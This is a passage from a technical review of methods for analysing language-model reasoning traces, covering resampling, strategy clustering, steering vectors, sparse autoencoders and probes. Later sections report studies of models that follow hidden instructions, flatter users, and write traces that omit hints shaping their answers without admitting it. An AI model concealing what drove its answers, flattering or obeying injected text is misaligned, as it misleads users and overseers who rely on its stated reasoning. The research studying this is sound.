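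The prefixes also came from the same 1,000 traces as the graph. Unless the developers excluded a prefix's own trace, that trace would normally be among the 20 best matches and reveal one likely outcome. The methods without clusters could have had the same advantage, so this probably doesn't explain why the graph beat them. Testing on prefixes from newly sampled traces would remove the doubt.

For prediction alone, showing 20 traces to a strong model is simpler than clustering 1,000 and works about as well. The developers tried showing Gemini all 1,000 traces on one puzzle, which cost about $280 and gave a slightly higher error than showing it 20.

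### Clustering by strategy

The developers also built a coarser graph using a method they call algorithmic step clustering. They gave about 100 of the 1,000 traces to a strong language model, which listed the main strategies and some keywords for each. A program then searched every trace for the keywords and labeled the text between matches. Each label had to cover at least a couple of sentences, so that a passing mention was less likely to count as a change of strategy. They had first asked a language model to label the traces directly, but found this unreliable.

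A list based on 100 traces can miss rare strategies. If the model uses a strategy in 1% of traces, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reading some of the traces with few keyword matches would help find missing strategies.

Two prompts with a known structure served as checks. In one, the model had to choose between two explanations for a software bug, each with its own two follow-up tests. As expected, the graph was a tree, with no edges between tests on opposite branches. Some edges led from a test back to the other explanation, where the model had reconsidered. However, the prompt listed the explanations and tests, so their keywords were unusually easy to find.

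The other prompt was to find the minimum of x² + y² when x + y = 10. Calculus, completing the square and a standard inequality between averages all lead to x = y. In the graph, several starting strategies converged on x = y. A strong edge led from x = y back to the inequality, which suggests that gpt-oss-20b tends to use the inequality as a check.

Traces for the hexadecimal problem were harder to group by strategy. The two main strategies were converting 66666₁₆ to decimal and counting four bits per digit, then removing the leading zero. Many traces switched between them repeatedly, and one changed strategy four times. The model often returned to an earlier strategy to check its work, so assigning each trace a single strategy would hide much of what happened.

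Strategy graphs can also show differences between models. The task was to find a³ + b³, which is 133, given a + b = 7 and ab = 10. Many gpt-oss-20b traces reached the final arithmetic and then went back to an earlier strategy to check it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 commonly switched between two strategies and never used the fact that a and b are the roots of a quadratic equation. A node may be missing only because the model words the idea differently from the keyword list, so it is worth searching the traces by hand before concluding that a model never uses a strategy.

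### Deciding whether two solutions share a strategy

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two solutions share a strategy. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people compare the strategies in 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems. Measures based on word overlap and embeddings often did not match these judgements. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer, whatever their strategy. Small changes in wording or notation also made two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches.

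The researchers then had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. GPT-5.2 differed from the annotators on only two of the 64 pairs on which they agreed. Its other ten disagreements were among the 16 disputed pairs, whose labels the researchers had settled themselves. A model judge therefore seems reliable for clear cases, but the number of strategies it finds will depend partly on how it groups the unclear ones.

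*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) sets its clustering threshold using human labels instead of choosing it by eye. Two annotators labelled 600 pairs as the same or a different strategy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). On separate pairs, the finished pipeline had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. The paper also calculates an effective number of strategies, which gives less weight to rare ones:

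effective number = exp(−the sum, over all strategies, of s × ln s)

Here s is a strategy's share of the solutions. Shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give an effective number of 2.2.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) has a language model summarise the approach in each solution, then clusters the summaries. Two models produced similar clusters, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.72, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. But if a solution tries several approaches, the summary covers only the last one, which would remove the back-and-forth in the hexadecimal problem. As another check, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reran its pipeline twice on 20 problems to see whether new strategies appeared.

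### Intermediate guesses that recur

Traces can also have intermediate answers in common. To compare the mid-guesses (confident answers that the model later changed) in two traces of the same problem, Scalena and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = number of guesses in both traces ÷ number of guesses in either trace

The median similarity between traces was 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, with 16 traces sampled per problem. Two traces with six guesses each have this similarity if they share five of their seven distinct guesses (5 ÷ 7). Most guesses therefore recurred between traces, even though the model sampled each trace independently.

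The figure depends on how the researchers handled traces without any mid-guesses. With their confidence threshold, 59% of the gpt-oss-20b traces in a related analysis had none. If the researchers counted two empty sets as identical, pairs of such traces would raise the median.

Scalena and colleagues also report that the guesses come at similar points in different traces. The median standard deviation of a guess's relative position was 0.005, compared with 0.011 when positions were randomly exchanged between problems. Both numbers are surprisingly small, since guesses spread evenly over a trace would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. Median trace lengths in this dataset were mostly between 250 and 900 tokens, so even a ten-token sentence takes up more than 1% of a typical trace. This makes the evidence that guesses recur at the same point weaker than the evidence that they recur at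 all.

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) uses the answers proposed during a trace as the nodes of a graph. It combines the graphs of many traces and removes infrequent nodes and edges, for example with a cutoff of 0.3. Pruning makes the graph easier to read but can remove the most interesting part. In the first coat example, only 20% of traces reached 75 euros, so a cutoff of 0.3 would delete the right answer.

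### Estimating the effect of a cluster

A step that recurs in many traces may be wrong or have no effect on the answer. Parulekar and colleagues warn that support from many traces is "corroboration, not verification". In one of their tax-law questions, eight of 12 traces wrongly assumed that a person named Alice was the taxpayer, and only the other four reached the right answer.

A strong association with correct answers also doesn't show that a step causes them. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) ranks several traces for the same question by the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning. Choosing the trace with the lowest share raised accuracy more than choosing by length or by the amount of reviewing. The paper calls this causal evidence, but it shows only that the measure predicts correctness. Choosing this way would raise accuracy just as much if an early misunderstanding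 caused both the abandoned steps and the wrong answer. The paper also edits traces directly, which is a better test of cause.

The filtered difference used earlier for single steps can be extended to a cluster. The researcher takes m traces that contain a step from the cluster and resamples around the first such step in each, using cluster membership instead of a similarity threshold to discard restatements. The effect of the cluster is the average difference in success rate:

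effect = (1 ÷ m) × the sum, over the m traces, of (Q − Q′)

As before, Q is the success rate with the step and Q′ is the success rate with a different step. If the idea often returns later in the rollouts, Macar and colleagues' resilience procedure is also needed.

With 50 traces and 100 rollouts on each side, the estimate takes 10,000 rollouts, or only about 1.6 million tokens for traces of 316 tokens. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is about 0.02, or somewhat more if the filter removes many rollouts.

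The differences for individual traces are also worth reporting, because steps in the same cluster can have very different effects, as the two self-checks in the geometry problem did.

The estimate covers only traces in which the model wrote the step. In the coat example, the remark about the raised price may help in the 10 traces that contain it but not in the other 90, where the model may have reasoned differently. Testing the remark in those 90 means inserting a version of it, preferably one sampled from the model at that point.

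Strategies can be compared in a similar way. Rollouts from the same prefix differ only because of random sampling, so sorting them by their next step works like a randomised experiment, but sorting them by the strategy they eventually use doesn't, because that strategy depends on what happened earlier in the rollout. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) similarly argues that a causal estimate of an agent's action may take into account the text before the action, but not what came after it. In the hexadecimal problem, for example, a model may convert to decimal late in a trace because it has found a mistake in its first answer. Comparing traces that convert with those that don't would then attribute the effect of finding the mistake to the conversion.

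## Finding internal features that recur and testing whether they act

Researchers can also record a model's activations while it writes its branches and look for internal features that recur, such as a direction that is active whenever the model abandons an approach. A feature can accompany a step without contributing to it, so researchers again test for an effect by making a change and drawing rollouts, this time changing the activations instead of the text.

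### From recorded activations to steered rollouts

A complete analysis would have five steps:

1. Sample many branches and record the activations in one layer at steps that match in meaning.
2. Turn each activation into a list of features.
3. Count how many branches each feature is active in, and how often those branches end in each outcome.
4. Discard features that only track certain words or the position in the trace.
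5. Amplify or suppress each remaining feature while the model writes, and compare many rollouts with and without the change. Repeat this with random directions of the same size as a control.

Suppose a feature is active in 30 of 100 branches about the coat. Of those 30, 24 (80%) reach 75 euros, compared with 28 (40%) of the other 70. The feature may only respond to the word "raised", so the researcher checks whether the gap remains among branches that contain that word. If the gap remains, the next step is to suppress the feature. Even if the feature causes the whole gap, suppressing it lowers the overall success rate only from 52% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the researcher needs about 270 rollouts with the feature suppressed and 270 without.

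The researcher also has to choose the token at which to record activations. Branches of one prefix have identical activations until they split, so a feature at the last shared token can explain the prefix's success rate but not why one branch succeeded and another failed. After the split, features can differ between branches, but by then the text differs too.

Published studies have carried out parts of this procedure. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) recorded activations after every sentence and paired them with rollouts from the same point. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) extracted features from whole steps and steered with them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) tested whether features respond only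 to words. The full procedure is best treated as a proposal. It would count one feature across branches, check whether wording or position explains it, and then steer with it in rollouts from the same prefixes.

### Steering vectors for backtracking and doubt

The simplest way to find a direction for a known behaviour is to subtract one average activation from another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used this difference of means:

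u = average activation where the behaviour occurs − average activation over the whole dataset

The study used responses to 500 tasks in ten categories from three distilled DeepSeek models, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each behaviour. The first average covers the labelled passages and the token just before each one, where the model is about to start the behaviour.

The second average also includes examples of the behaviour, but this matters little. If 10% of the data shows backtracking, the difference points in the same direction as it would against non-backtracking text alone and is 90% as long. Venhoff and colleagues rescale every vector to the length of the average activation anyway, so adding one is a large change to the model's activations.

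To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the next-token predictions:

change ≈ u · (gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation)

They chose middle layers, such as layer 12 of the Llama-based model, and avoided early layers where the vectors mostly reflected individual tokens. The paper suggests KL divergence as the output measure, but KL divergence from the unchanged predictions has zero gradient at those predictions, so anyone reimplementing the method would need to check which measure the published code uses.

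On 50 new tasks, adding a vector raised the share of tokens showing backtracking, uncertainty or example testing, and subtracting it lowered the share. These results show that steering changes how the model writes, but not whether it changes the model's answers or makes it backtrack at useful moments instead of just writing "Wait" more often. They also don't show how steering changes the distribution of outcomes, because the researchers used greedy decoding and capped each response at 1,000 tokens.

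Reasoning training seems to make these behaviours more common. Venhoff and colleagues compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones and found more backtracking, uncertainty and example testing in the reasoning models, whose responses averaged 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to rebuild a reasoning model by steering its base model with vectors for different categories of reasoning, using rules taken from the reasoning model to apply them. This recovers a very different share of the reasoning model's performance for models trained by reinforcement learning than for models distilled from another model's traces. Many steering results in this field come from distilled models, so they may not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning.

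### Token-level sparse autoencoders

A difference of means needs a behaviour that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, instead learns thousands of features from unlabelled activations. One common version, the Top-K SAE, works as follows:

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the activation at one token and z is the list of feature strengths. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂. Older versions use a penalty on the total strength of the features instead of TopK.

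Counting features across branches takes care because each step contains many tokens. A feature that activates at random on 1% of tokens will appear in 26% of 30-token sentences. Longer steps will also seem to contain more features. Comparing steps of similar length, or counting active tokens instead of active steps, avoids this.

False positives are an even bigger problem with features than with steps, because an SAE can have 65,536 features. Researchers therefore need to choose candidate features on some prompts and test them on others.

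### Discovering directions without labels

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of step length by recording one activation per step. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve 500 mathematics problems, split the responses at line breaks, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activations at those breaks.

The SAE learns without labels, but the researchers still needed labels to decide which features to steer. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and everything else. The researchers found the features most active on reflection steps, dropped those that were also strongly active on other behaviours, and averaged the rest into one direction w of length 1. They then changed the activation h at the end of each step:

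h′ = h − α × (w · h) × w

Setting α to 1 removes the activation's component along w, and a negative α amplifies it. The number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 problems changed with α. The paper lists the counts in an order that contradicts its formula, so the table is based on the assumption that the signs of α are reversed.

| Activation along the reflection direction | Reflection steps |
|---|---|
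| Reversed, at half strength | 58.6 |
| Removed | 73.6 |
| Unchanged | 90.5 |
| Doubled | 131.0 |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 166.9 |

Removing the direction left 81% of the reflection steps in place, so most reflection doesn't depend on it, even though the direction can increase reflection. The direction also worked on other kinds of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, amplifying it raised the reflection count from 53.2 to 62.8, and suppressing it lowered the count to 45.4.

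The researchers steered this model at its final layer, which limits what we can conclude about its reasoning. After that layer, the model only converts the activation into scores for the next token, and it does not use the activation directly when processing later tokens. Steering can therefore affect the reasoning only by changing the first token of the next step. That token is often "Wait" or "Alternatively", either of which makes a reflective sentence likely. Directly raising or lowering the scores of those words might work just as well and would be a good control.

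Zhang and colleagues also searched for features that make the model more certain of its next token. Steering with these features reduced reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem in 30. They present confidence as a behaviour that is hard to define by words, but they again steered at the final layer, and the most visible change was that steps began with "Wait" less often and with calculations more often.

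### Step-level sparse autoencoders

An activation at a line break may not summarise the step before it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, train a network specifically to do this. An encoder reads the context and the step and produces a vector, which the method turns into features:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here h is the encoder's vector, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A decoder then receives the context and the features and tries to write the step again. Training minimises

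loss = −(average log probability of the step's tokens) + λ × (sum of the features)

Because the decoder already has the context, the features only need to encode what the step adds. The method adjusts λ during training to keep the sum of the features near a target of 10.

They built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B, and trained them on solutions from mathematics and programming datasets. To find out what information the features contain, they trained small classifiers to predict properties of each step. The baseline always guesses the most common label or the average length.

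| Input to the classifier | Step correct, GSM8K | Step correct, MATH-500 | Step follows logically, MATH-500 | Error in step length, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 33.3 tokens |
| Token-level SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 30.3 tokens |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 1.9 tokens |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 1.6 tokens |

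The step-level features predicted length much better than the token-level SAE's features did, but were slightly worse at identifying correct steps on MATH-500. Their advantage on length is expected, because the encoder reads the whole step and is trained to retain enough information to reconstruct it.

The results also don't support the paper's suggestion that models partly represent whether a step is correct before they write it, because the features describe steps that already exist. The features also come from a separately trained encoder run on other people's solutions, not from a reasoning model's own activations. The method is therefore more useful for comparing and clustering steps than for explaining why a model wrote them.

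The researchers tested whether the features were separate from context by decoding one step's features in a different context. Three language models rated the results between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5 for independence from the original context. In one case study, swapping the features that differed between two steps also swapped their reasoning strategies. This suggests a way to make controlled edits, but case studies don't measure how often it works.

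### Testing for word-driven features

Many studies look for reasoning features by comparing activations on reasoning text with activations on ordinary text. These texts also differ in vocabulary, so the comparison would pick out a feature for the word "therefore". Ma and colleagues tested how often this happens.

The researchers give a theoretical reason to expect an SAE to capture recurring cues more readily than varied content. Suppose the activations on reasoning text combine one stable cue, such as "wait", with varied content spread over many directions. An SAE that penalises the total strength of its features then drops any component below a fixed size. It keeps the cue, which always lies in the same direction, but the content is split into many components that are too small to keep. If the penalty λ is 0.5 and the content has a typical size of 1, the SAE keeps at most 48% of the content's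 squared size when it is spread over 16 directions and at most 0.3% when it is spread over 144. The researchers describe this as a simplified model that motivates the experiments. A real SAE could learn separate features for common kinds of content.

The experiments used open SAEs for two Gemma 3 models and a distilled DeepSeek model. Reasoning text came from a mathematics dataset and a general one, and ordinary text from a large web collection, all cut into pieces of 64 tokens. The researchers ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of their typical spread:

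d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) ÷ pooled standard deviation

They kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words and phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They did this in several ways, including adding three words at the start, scattering them through the text, and inserting them together with the words that usually precede them. They classified each feature by the largest effect any of these methods produced. The overall shares in the table cover the 1,400 features from the 14 configurations in the main results.

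| Class | Effect of the inserted words (d) | Range across configurations | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | At least 0.8 | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 26% |

The paper's headline result is that inserting a few words activates 45–90% of candidates, but this includes weak effects. Only 23–66% of candidates show a large effect.

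Gemini 3 Pro then put the context-dependent features through a harder test. It read the words and passages that activated a feature and proposed an explanation of what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample, ordinary text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning passages that should leave it inactive. Ordinary text counted if the activation reached half of its highest value on the original reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and then judged whether the feature tracked reasoning.

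The researchers tested up to 20 features in each configuration, 248 in total, and none passed. Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or on formal phrases such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues also steered one Gemma model with each of its three top-ranked features. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering damaged the model's output generally, for instance by preventing it from giving a valid answer. The intervention added twice the feature's maximum activation, which may have been too strong.

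### What defenders of these features can answer

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. They acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that a feature may mix a verbal cue with some part of the reasoning. A group of features could then track backtracking even if each feature fails the test on its own.

A defender could also question how strict the tests are. Cohen's d depends on the spread of the activations, so a small rise can count as a large effect. Suppose a feature averages 0.5 on ordinary text with a standard deviation of 1, and inserted words raise the average to 1.5. The effect size is 1.0, so the feature counts as token-driven. But if the feature averages 10 on reasoning text, the words account for only about a tenth of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text. Reporting the rise as a share of that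 difference would show how much of it the words explain.

The search for counterexamples is also adversarial, so a feature that usually tracks reasoning might still fail on a few of the resulting texts. It would help to run the same search on features that clearly track something other than words, such as a topic that people can describe in many ways. If those features also fail, the test is too strict for us to learn much from it about reasoning features in particular.

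We can also know what activates a feature without knowing what it does. Kortukov and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who distinguish SAE features that respond to the input from features that affect the output and find that steering works better with the latter. A feature that is active on "Wait" might still help the model start a check. Inserting words into text can't rule this out, but suppressing the feature and drawing rollouts could test it.

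These replies do not refute the paper's main result. A difference in activation between reasoning and ordinary text is very weak evidence that a feature represents reasoning, and anyone who finds a feature this way should at least test whether inserting the words that most activate it into ordinary text has the same effect. Comparing branches of the same prompt reduces the problem, since they share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but doesn't remove it, because the branches that backtrack will usually be the ones that contain "Wait". The tests also don't account for position. A feature that grows stronger towards the end of every trace would look like a feature for checking, which also tends to come late.

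### Suppressing a feature and getting more reasoning

Suppressing a feature can change how a model writes for thousands of tokens afterwards, as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports for a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

They compared the model's usual thinking mode with one in which it answers without a chain of thought, training a separate Top-K SAE with 65,536 features for each. In the thinking mode, feature 4416 produced 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. It was active on phrases such as "let's see" and in the middle of calculations. In the other mode, the strongest activations on easy problems came from four features, and the leading one was active mostly on mathematical notation.

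The researchers conclude that thinking relies on a few intense features. However, the two SAEs learned different features from different data, with different training settings, so the features' strengths aren't directly comparable. A single SAE trained on both modes would allow a cleaner comparison.

For the causal test, they took the three features with the highest total activation on easy problems and suppressed one at a time, only inside the chain of thought:

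z′ = (1 − α) × z

An α of 1 switches the feature off. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 1 but don't say which one produced the published results. "Reflective markers" in the table are 16 expressions such as "wait" and "hmm".

| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Reflective markers per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
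| LaTeX expressions per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Share of answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Different words as a share of all words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Suppressing any of the three features made the model write more, and almost none of its answers kept the required format. Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra text as compensation for disrupted reasoning that makes no progress.

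A test on one forward pass would show how suppression changes the probability of the next token, but not that the trace becomes five times as long. It could even be misleading about the direction of the effect. Suppose the original trace has 2,000 tokens and 30 reflective markers per 1,000, or 60 in total. Suppressing feature 4416 lowers the rate to about 10.6 per 1,000 but lengthens the trace to 10,200 tokens, so the total rises to about 108. The feature therefore seems to encourage reflection when measured by the rate, but to discourage it when measured by the total.

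It is less certain that this is compensation, because a broken model may also repeat itself and fail to stop. The fall in the share of distinct words doesn't show which explanation is right, since longer texts always repeat more words. If the number of distinct words grows with the square root of the length, which is roughly realistic, a 454% increase in length would lower the share by 58% without any unusual repetition. The reported fall was 63%. For feature 4416, the expected fall is 56%, but the reported fall was only 37%.

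The formatting results may also follow from the length. The model puts its answer in a box after the chain of thought, so an unfinished chain has no box, whether or not the feature affects formatting. Counting only the traces that finish would separate an effect of length from a direct effect on formatting.

Cheng and colleagues chose the most active features in the layer and report no results for suppressing random ones of similar strength, which is the most important missing comparison. If suppressing those also made the traces much longer, the effect would have little to do with reasoning. Another useful control would be to run the model with the SAE in place and nothing suppressed, since replacing activations with imperfect reconstructions can also cause damage.

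### Predicting branches from hidden states

If the model's activations (also called hidden states) already contain the outcome distribution, a trained probe could estimate it in one pass, without new rollouts. The aim here is to estimate the probabilities while several outcomes are still possible, whereas the probes of Scalena and colleagues detect that an answer is settled.

Kortukov and colleagues tested this on decisions such as whether to refuse a request, follow an instruction hidden in the data, or flatter the user. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from four open-weight reasoning models, and drew ten more rollouts after every sentence. Between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both outcomes, depending on the model and dataset. They then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict the share of rollouts that showed the behaviour, and tested the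 probes on different prompts.

The probes correctly predicted which outcome was more likely 64–91% of the time. For refusals, hidden instructions and flattery, the predicted probability was typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. Part of this error comes from the labels, which are estimated from ten rollouts and are off by 0.12 on average when the true probability is 0.5. The same noise affects individual examples. In one, the model complied in 70% of rollouts when its response started with "Okay, so I need to", compared with 40% for "Alright, so I need to". With ten rollouts each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.21, so it could easily be chance.

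Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes only on the final answers, where the behaviour has already happened. These probes were much worse at predicting it from earlier sentences, though the gap narrowed towards the end of the chain of thought. They conclude that models have separate features for detecting a behaviour in the text and for predicting it. Steering vectors usually come from text that already shows the behaviour, so they mostly capture the detection features.

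A probe might also predict the outcome only from what the text so far implies, as a careful reader could. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) controlled for this with a second model in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*. They used the method from *Forking Paths* to measure the outcome distribution at each token of Llama-3.2-3B's responses to ten algebra problems. Llama-3.2-3B isn't trained as a reasoning model. They then trained one probe on Llama's own hidden states and another on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states as it processed the same text.

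| Prediction based on | KL divergence from the measured distribution |
|---|---|
| Llama's hidden states | 0.11 |
| Gemma's hidden states | 0.19 |
| The most common answer only | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

Another model can therefore get most of the information from the text, and Llama's own states add some more. Gemma is smaller, so part of the gap may arise because it represents the problem less well. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out tokens from the same responses they used for training. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions, so a probe could do well by interpolating between them. Testing on a new response to the same problem would be more convincing.

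Even a perfect probe could predict only the probability of each branch, not which one the model will take. The hidden state just before one of the sudden shifts found in *Forking Paths* can at best show that two outcomes are possible.

Hidden states may also contain answers that the chain of thought never reaches. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites experiments in which copying hidden states from a chain into another run could recover the right answer, even when the chain had ended in a wrong one.

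### Does a predictive feature act?

A probe can predict an outcome even if the direction it reads doesn't influence that outcome. Kortukov and colleagues use their probes to control the model by selecting its text. At each step, the model writes several candidate sentences, and the method keeps the one after which the probe assigns the highest probability to the desired behaviour. The edits are on-policy because the model writes every sentence itself, and the researchers report almost no loss of quality. On gpt-oss-20b, the method worked on two datasets where ordinary steering failed. But it would work equally well if the model never used the direction, as long as the direction predicted the outcome.

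Researchers have to change the activations to test the direction itself. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) does this for decisions about whether to call an external tool. Activations recorded before the model writes any reasoning predict the decision, and steering along the corresponding direction reverses some decisions. A control direction of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, reversed none. This control makes the result much stronger evidence that the particular direction matters. *U-Space* (2026) instead steers a chosen part of the reasoning, and gives an example in which adding a direction for ambiguity makes the model less confident in that part.

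Zur and colleagues tested when in a response steering works. In one example, the model has to work out the percentage gain or loss on a book, and the response settles on a 3% loss when the right answer is a 3% profit. They computed the difference of means between 500 responses that ended in the right answer and 500 that didn't. For each token, they added this difference from that token onwards, drew ten continuations, and measured how far the share of right answers rose above its usual level. The rise was fairly large until token 114, the word "loss", and then dropped almost to zero, just as the outcome distribution shifted to the wrong answer. Across tokens, the rise and the usual share of right answers had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales.

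Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is still uncertain. However, the correlation they report comes from a single example, and it relates steering to the probability of one answer, which is not the same as uncertainty. Their choice of steering vector may also bias the result towards their conclusion. The vector came from around token 200, where the response has probably already stated its answer, so it is likely to capture what Kortukov and colleagues call detection more than what they call prediction.

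A steering effect of constant strength would produce much the same pattern. Suppose steering always multiplies the odds of the right answer by four. If that answer starts at 50%, its probability rises to 80%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If it starts at 1%, it rises to only 3.9%. Steering would then seem to stop working once the model had settled on another answer, even though its effect on the odds hadn't changed. Comparing how much steering changes the odds before and after a turning point would show whether the model really becomes harder to steer. At a starting probability of 1%, this comparison takes hundreds of rollouts per token instead of ten.

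## Measuring influences that the trace never mentions

Removing a step and resampling can only test the influence of what the model wrote. Something in the prompt can shape the answer without appearing in the trace, and then there is no sentence to remove. Researchers study such influences by changing the prompt and measuring how much of the effect on the answer passes through the trace.

### Faithfulness and hints

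A trace is faithful if it matches the reasoning that led the model to its answer. Suppose someone adds "A friend says it costs 80 euros" to the coat problem. The model writes that the rise and the cut cancel out, answers 80 and never mentions the friend. This trace leaves out something that shaped the answer, but what the model wrote may still have affected the answer. The remark may have made the model more likely to take the shortcut, which may then have led it to 80.

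Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether models' traces mention hints that influence their answers, in a study summarised in *Reasoning for No Reason*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and a message about unauthorised access to the answer. When a model gave the hinted answer, another model checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. When the hint seemed to have influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

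These rates depend heavily on the task. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to medical questions. Two open-weight models mentioned it in 81–98% of their traces, but much less often in their visible responses.

The rates also depend on the model that checks for mentions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the checking model agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. If all three figures describe the same sample, only about 16% of the traces mentioned the hint, and a checker that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the labels about 84% of the time.

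That paper argues that many traces which omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a decision. As evidence, it reports how often at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With a professor's hint, this share was nearly 90% for one small model at k = 16. But the share can only rise as k grows. If each trace independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will do so 81% of the time, regardless of why the others omit it.

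Asking the model what influenced it doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that places a hint at the start of the trace, checks whether the answer changes, and then asks the model why. As the title indicates, the traces affected the answers, but the models didn't say so.

### Two routes from a hint to an answer

Causal mediation analysis separates the direct effect of a hint on the answer from the indirect effect that passes through the trace. The researcher combines each version of the prompt with each version of the trace and compares the answers. The table gives invented probabilities of answering 80 in the coat problem.

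| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 60% |
| Prompt with the hint | 20% | 90% |

The direct effect comes from adding the hint to the prompt and keeping the original trace:

direct effect = 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points

The indirect effect comes from changing only the trace:

indirect effect = 60% − 10% = 50 percentage points

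The total effect is 80 points, which is more than the two parts combined, because the hint and the trace reinforce each other. The share that passes through the trace therefore depends on which prompt we use when we change the trace. It is 50 ÷ 80, or 63%, without the hint, and 70 ÷ 80, or 88%, with the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports these effects for traces that omit the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for three small non-reasoning models on all three datasets. The results for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, were mixed. When the hint gave the answer in the prompt's metadata, the indirect effect was negative, so these traces made the hinted answer less likely.

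### Transplant resampling

The comparison above uses whole traces. Macar and colleagues developed a version that shows where in the trace the influence builds up:

1. Give the model a question with a hint, and keep a trace that ends in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
2. Cut the trace after its first i sentences.
3. Attach those sentences to the same question without the hint.
4. Draw 100 rollouts and record the share that end in the hinted answer.
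5. Repeat for every i, from the first sentence to the last.

The new prompt contains no hint, so any rise above the model's usual rate has to come from the transplanted sentences.

The researchers tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MMLU questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", which always favoured a wrong option. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They then chose 40 of the questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each one picked by hand a trace that never mentioned the hint.

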